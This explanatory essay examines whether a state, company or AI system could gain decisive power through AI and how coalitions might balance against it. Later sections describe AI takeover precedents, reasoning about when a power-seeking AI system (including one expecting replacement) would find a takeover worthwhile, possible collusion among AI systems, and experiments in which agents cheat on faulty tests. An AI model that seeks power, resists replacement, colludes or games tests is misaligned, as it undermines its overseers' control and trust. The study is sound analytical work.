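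A country or bloc with more than half of world output, however, could stop trading with the others and still outgrow them. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a third of their combined output to eight thirds, the United States would have a little over 70 percent of the world total. Together with its allies, it already has more than half. Davidson is tentative about all this, and he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

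A leader that grew this way would break no international rule and take nothing from anyone. Walt's theory predicts a mild response to such a rise, at least until others feel threatened by the leader. Fiammenghi would expect opposition once the leader passed a third of the total, even if it had grown peacefully.

### Cutting off trade, copying and precedent

No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be expensive. But if output fell by two-thirds everywhere, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and rapid growth would soon make up the loss. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that kept it ahead. However, assuming that output would fall equally everywhere favors the leader. The others could go on trading among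 themselves, so a country that left would probably lose more than they did.

He finds the objection about copying harder to answer. A country at the frontier has to discover new technology, while one behind it can imitate, as Japan and China did during their fast growth in the twentieth century. To prevent copying, the American government would have to stop its companies from selling abroad, although the sales would make the country richer. AI would also be most useful in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI might teach German workers to make robots in existing German factories, and those robots could then build the next generation in Germany.

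Copying may be too slow to check the leader if only the leader has advanced AI. Suppose its AI speeds up invention a hundredfold while foreign engineers still need a year to take a product apart and learn to make it. By then the product will be long out of date. So copying is a check mainly when lagging countries have AI nearly as good as the leader's, or can buy access to it.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. In that case, the stronger side would be a coalition.

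Members of such a bloc might worry that they would be outgrown in turn. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. The same distrust can keep a weak actor out of a coalition against a strong one, but here it protects the people the bloc would outgrow. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, or that a single country might outgrow the others, with a government that could stop any part from breaking away. After the quarrels over tariffs and Greenland, the second answer looks more reliable than the first.

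### When an early lead lasts

Sytsma (2026) modelled the competing effects of copying and reinvestment in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower can no longer realistically restore the balance. He distinguishes this capacity for dominance from any wish to use it.

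The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. In the simplest case hardware is plentiful and only two gaps matter. If x is the gap in quality and z the gap in use, then once any temporary head start has ended:

yearly change in x = λₓx + βz

yearly change in z = ρx + λ_z z

The two λs are usually negative, because the follower copies the leader's technology and the leader runs out of new places to use it. The other terms widen the gaps, because greater use gives the leader experience that improves its AI (β), and better AI encourages greater use (ρ). A lead fades if λₓ times λ_z is greater than β times ρ, and grows if it is smaller.

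When λ is −0.14, a gap halves about every five years if nothing else affects it. Suppose both λs are −0.14, β equals ρ, and the leader is equally far ahead in quality and use.

| β and ρ | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | Halves every 5 years |
| 0.10 | Halves every 17 years |
| 0.14 | Stays the same |
| 0.20 | Doubles every 12 years |

Sytsma measures the gaps as logarithms, so if a leader's AI is twice as good as its rival's, doubling the gap makes it four times as good.

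In this model, a small lead grows if feedback is strong, and a large lead fades if feedback is weak. This differs from a rule based on a threshold, such as a third or a half of world power. If AI improves itself, λₓ may become positive, and then the lead grows regardless of the other parameters. A chip shortage slows the leader but can also protect it, if the leader spends its extra income on hardware faster than the follower can.

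Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions. Early leads faded in some runs, while modest leads grew into extreme dominance in others. The follower's countermeasures were much more effective while the gap was small. They also worked better against leads built on wide use and investment than against leads built on self-improving AI.

Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that it does what its owners want. The more important simplification for coalitions is that his model treats the follower as a single bloc. In the five-actor case, the four smaller actors first have to agree to act together, and the model starts after they have done so. If the model is right that early action is worth far more than late action, the time governments spend negotiating with one another does more damage than the model can show.

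### Stopping a leader by force

Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention. But a country that expects its share of world output to shrink to almost nothing faces an extreme form of the commitment problem, and it may prefer to fight while it can. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* discusses whether the United States should race to build AI that gives it a decisive advantage. It suggests that China might hinder the American project, start its own, or strike first if it thought the Americans were about to succeed.

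Nuclear weapons also weaken the link between wealth and domination. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's and roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either. A country with 90 percent of world output might still be unable to control one that could destroy its cities, though it is doubtful that this would last. A country whose economy was hundreds of times larger than its rivals' might learn to find their submarines and shoot down their missiles, so its rivals would have reason to act before it did.

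Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to turn this danger into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which resembles nuclear mutual assured destruction. The expectation that rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded should deter any state from an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI. They think sabotage would be relatively easy, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

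This would greatly change how many states are needed to counter a rising power. In the five-actor case, all four of the others are needed to outweigh it from year seven on. But a single determined saboteur might be enough at any point, as long as the project was fragile. States would then not need to share out troops or trust their allies, although each would still prefer that another state took the risk of retaliation.

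The weak point is knowing when to act. A leader that grows as Davidson describes never makes an obviously aggressive bid, only small moves such as building another data centre or selling a little less abroad, none of which is worth a war. The nearest precedent is the June 2025 bombing of Iranian nuclear sites, but the attackers there were far stronger than Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat working between nuclear powers, against projects whose progress outsiders may misjudge by a year or more.

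### One company

Davidson also thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor caught up. The world has roughly $400 trillion of productive capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would have to double its capital every month, which would give it $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that capital would double once a year soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later thought its chances somewhat better, because its AI might have improved itself a great deal before the nine months began.

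A leading AI developer's first obstacle would be its own government, which could tax, regulate or seize the company and would have strong security reasons to do so. Suppliers could resist too. ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines for producing advanced chips, could refuse the developer's terms and wait a few months for a competitor to offer better ones. The developer would have one advantage over a country, since it could more easily refuse sales that helped others copy it.

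### An AI system with aims of its own

Some writers worry that an AI system might seek power for itself rather than do what its owners want, and ask whether people could unite to stop it.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a small newcomer can sometimes defeat much larger societies by finding allies inside them. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. When he attacked Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from Tlaxcala, a state that resented Aztec power. Francisco Pizarro reached Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and at the end of a civil war, and ruled through captured or puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about 1,000 Portuguese, had taken several ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, although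 some of his enemies had more cannon.

Kokotajlo thinks these men had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better, and more experience with this kind of conquest. He suggests that an AI system might likewise need only a modest advantage. People might fight on both sides, and those taking advice from AI could win and then find that their advisers were in charge.

The Tlaxcalans were balancing when they allied with the Spanish, a distant power, against the Aztecs, a dangerous neighbour, much as Rhodes had done when it asked Rome for help against Macedon. They underestimated the Spanish because there were so few of them.

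In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a few exceptional Europeans conquered the Americas. He gives more weight to epidemics, divisions among the local peoples and steel weapons. The Tlaxcalans also had their own plans, and they did better out of their alliance with the Spanish than most, keeping self-government and some privileges under Spanish rule.

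Readers of Kokotajlo's essay raised the objection about disease as well. He replied that smallpox arrived after Cortés had already killed the emperor and fled the capital, that it struck his allies too, and that it played no part in the Indian Ocean. That is a fair answer for the timing in Mexico, but a weaker one for the later period, when epidemics kept killing local people while more settlers arrived.

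Kokotajlo also denies picking only the successes, and says that the conquerors had few failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have reached Mexico. Afonso himself failed to take Aden, a strategic port near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513. Small expeditions sometimes won, mostly where they found a divided society and allies with a grievance. For AI, this suggests that quarrels among people, which people can do something about, may matter more than how clever the system is.

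### Whether an attempt would be worth it

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, thinks the usual argument for expecting AI systems to seize power depends heavily on the assumption that some systems will be able to take over the world very easily, in many ways and with near certainty. For such a system, almost any ambition would make the attempt worthwhile. A system that might fail also has to consider how bad failure would be, how much better success would be than the best peaceful alternative, and whether it objects to some of the things it would have to do.

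Suppose success is worth 100 to the system. The table shows how likely success must be for an attempt to be worthwhile, ignoring objections to the means.

| Value of the best peaceful alternative | If failure is worth 0 | If failure is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 55% |
| 60 | 60% | 80% |
| 90 | 90% | 95% |

On this reasoning, a coalition can deter an AI system without being certain to defeat it. If the system values success at 100, failure at −100 and a peaceful alternative at 60, the coalition has to keep the system's chance of success below 80 percent. Offering the system a better alternative also helps, much as selective accommodation does among states. A system that expects its developer to replace it next year has a poor alternative and a reason to act soon.

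The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how a real system would value these outcomes or whether it would decide by weighing them. Carlsmith also accepts that a sufficiently powerful system could win easily, in which case the trade-offs would no longer restrain it. He thinks the choices of earlier, weaker systems still matter, partly because those systems could help people prepare for stronger ones.

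### Whether AI systems would take the same side

Much of a coalition's strength might consist of AI systems, so it matters which side they would join. Some writers expect them to side with one another against people. Many might be copies of the same model, they might become much better than people at making agreements, and they might share a grievance, such as having no legal rights. Carlsmith is more hopeful about preventing a single system from gaining a decisive advantage than about preventing systems with different aims from taking over together.

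Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, replies that AI systems would have no common cause. Different developers train different systems, and even systems built on the same model are later trained differently. Copies may each care about their own situation, as identical twins do. He expects AI systems' ability to cooperate to improve gradually, which would give people time to notice and respond. If AI systems did develop a shared grievance, people could remove it by giving them legal rights. He adds that power seldom becomes very concentrated among people, firms or countries, and that trade is usually more beneficial than war, even against a weak opponent.

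But rivals can ruin a third party without a common cause. Spain, Portugal and England fought one another while each took land overseas. Barnett's argument is good evidence that AI systems won't form a united bloc, but not that the other systems would defend people against an ambitious one. They could also stay out of the conflict or leave others to resist, as states with no common cause have often done.

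### What experiments with AI models have measured

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested which of the classic responses language models recommend to governments. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 scenarios about alliances, with different countries in the roles. Each scenario offered a choice between balancing and one alternative, which was bandwagoning, buck-passing or maximising power. All seven models recommended balancing most often, at similar rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended buck-passing more often than the others did.

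The result is weaker than it sounds, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, because balancing was the only option offered in every scenario. If the three alternatives came up equally often, a model choosing at random between the two options in each scenario would pick balancing half the time and each alternative about a sixth of the time. The models also date from 2024 and were advising states, so their answers are little evidence of what an AI system would do if another AI system were gaining power.

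In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), language models in simulated geopolitical crises often talked about deterrence and managing risk but rarely justified their actions by the need to balance power. In *GPS-Bench* (2026), models played American and foreign groups in a simulated dispute over chip export controls. They formed 77 coalitions in six rounds, and every agent joined at least one, but no coalition included members of both blocs. Because the models played human roles in both studies, the results may mostly reflect what people have written about politics.

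*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how AI agents influence one another. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and cheating was forbidden. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Others could read a shared record of their teammates' work.

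| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| Cheats that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, and the same warning | 20% |

In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On a second problem in the same networks, no agent cheated. The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

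This is a long way from an alliance, because the agents had no opponent and no shared aim. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all of which used programming tasks. The findings still qualify Barnett's reply, because the agents moved towards the same misconduct without agreeing on anything. Schweller saw the same kind of positive feedback among states that rush to join a winner. But some models didn't follow the rest, and honest agents could slow the spread if they spoke up early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

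### Visibility, speed and benefits

Governments could count a rival's divisions and battleships, though sometimes inaccurately. Outsiders can find most data centres, which are large and use a great deal of electricity, but they can't easily tell how good the software inside is, and a developer may keep its best model to itself. To judge whether a lead is about to become self-reinforcing, Sytsma suggests watching how fast AI use spreads, how much each bloc invests in hardware and how much experience improves its models. An AI system's intentions may be easier to study than a human leader's in one respect, because its developer can run it thousands of times in the same situation. But Vaid's agents behaved well alone but badly in groups, so testing one system at a time can mislead.

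The time to respond could be much shorter than any European government had. If Davidson's company doubled its capital every month while the rest of the world's capital stayed constant, its share of the total would stay below a third for seven and a half months. It would then cross the range Fiammenghi considers dangerous, from a third to 45 percent, in about three weeks. Even if its capital doubled only once a year, it would cross that range in under nine months, less than a third of the time France and Russia took to become allies.

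A leader in AI could also offer far more than money or land. It could sell medical advice or engineering work to every country at once, and serving one would barely reduce what it could offer the others. Companies and citizens who depended on it might then oppose their governments joining a coalition. But selling widely also helps customers catch up, while a leader that keeps its best AI at home has less to offer them. States that gave land to their partners had a similar problem.

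Davidson also mentions that AI might let countries make promises they cannot break, though he doesn't explain how. That would solve the commitment problem for a rising power, and allies who feared one another could use the same method to hold a coalition together.
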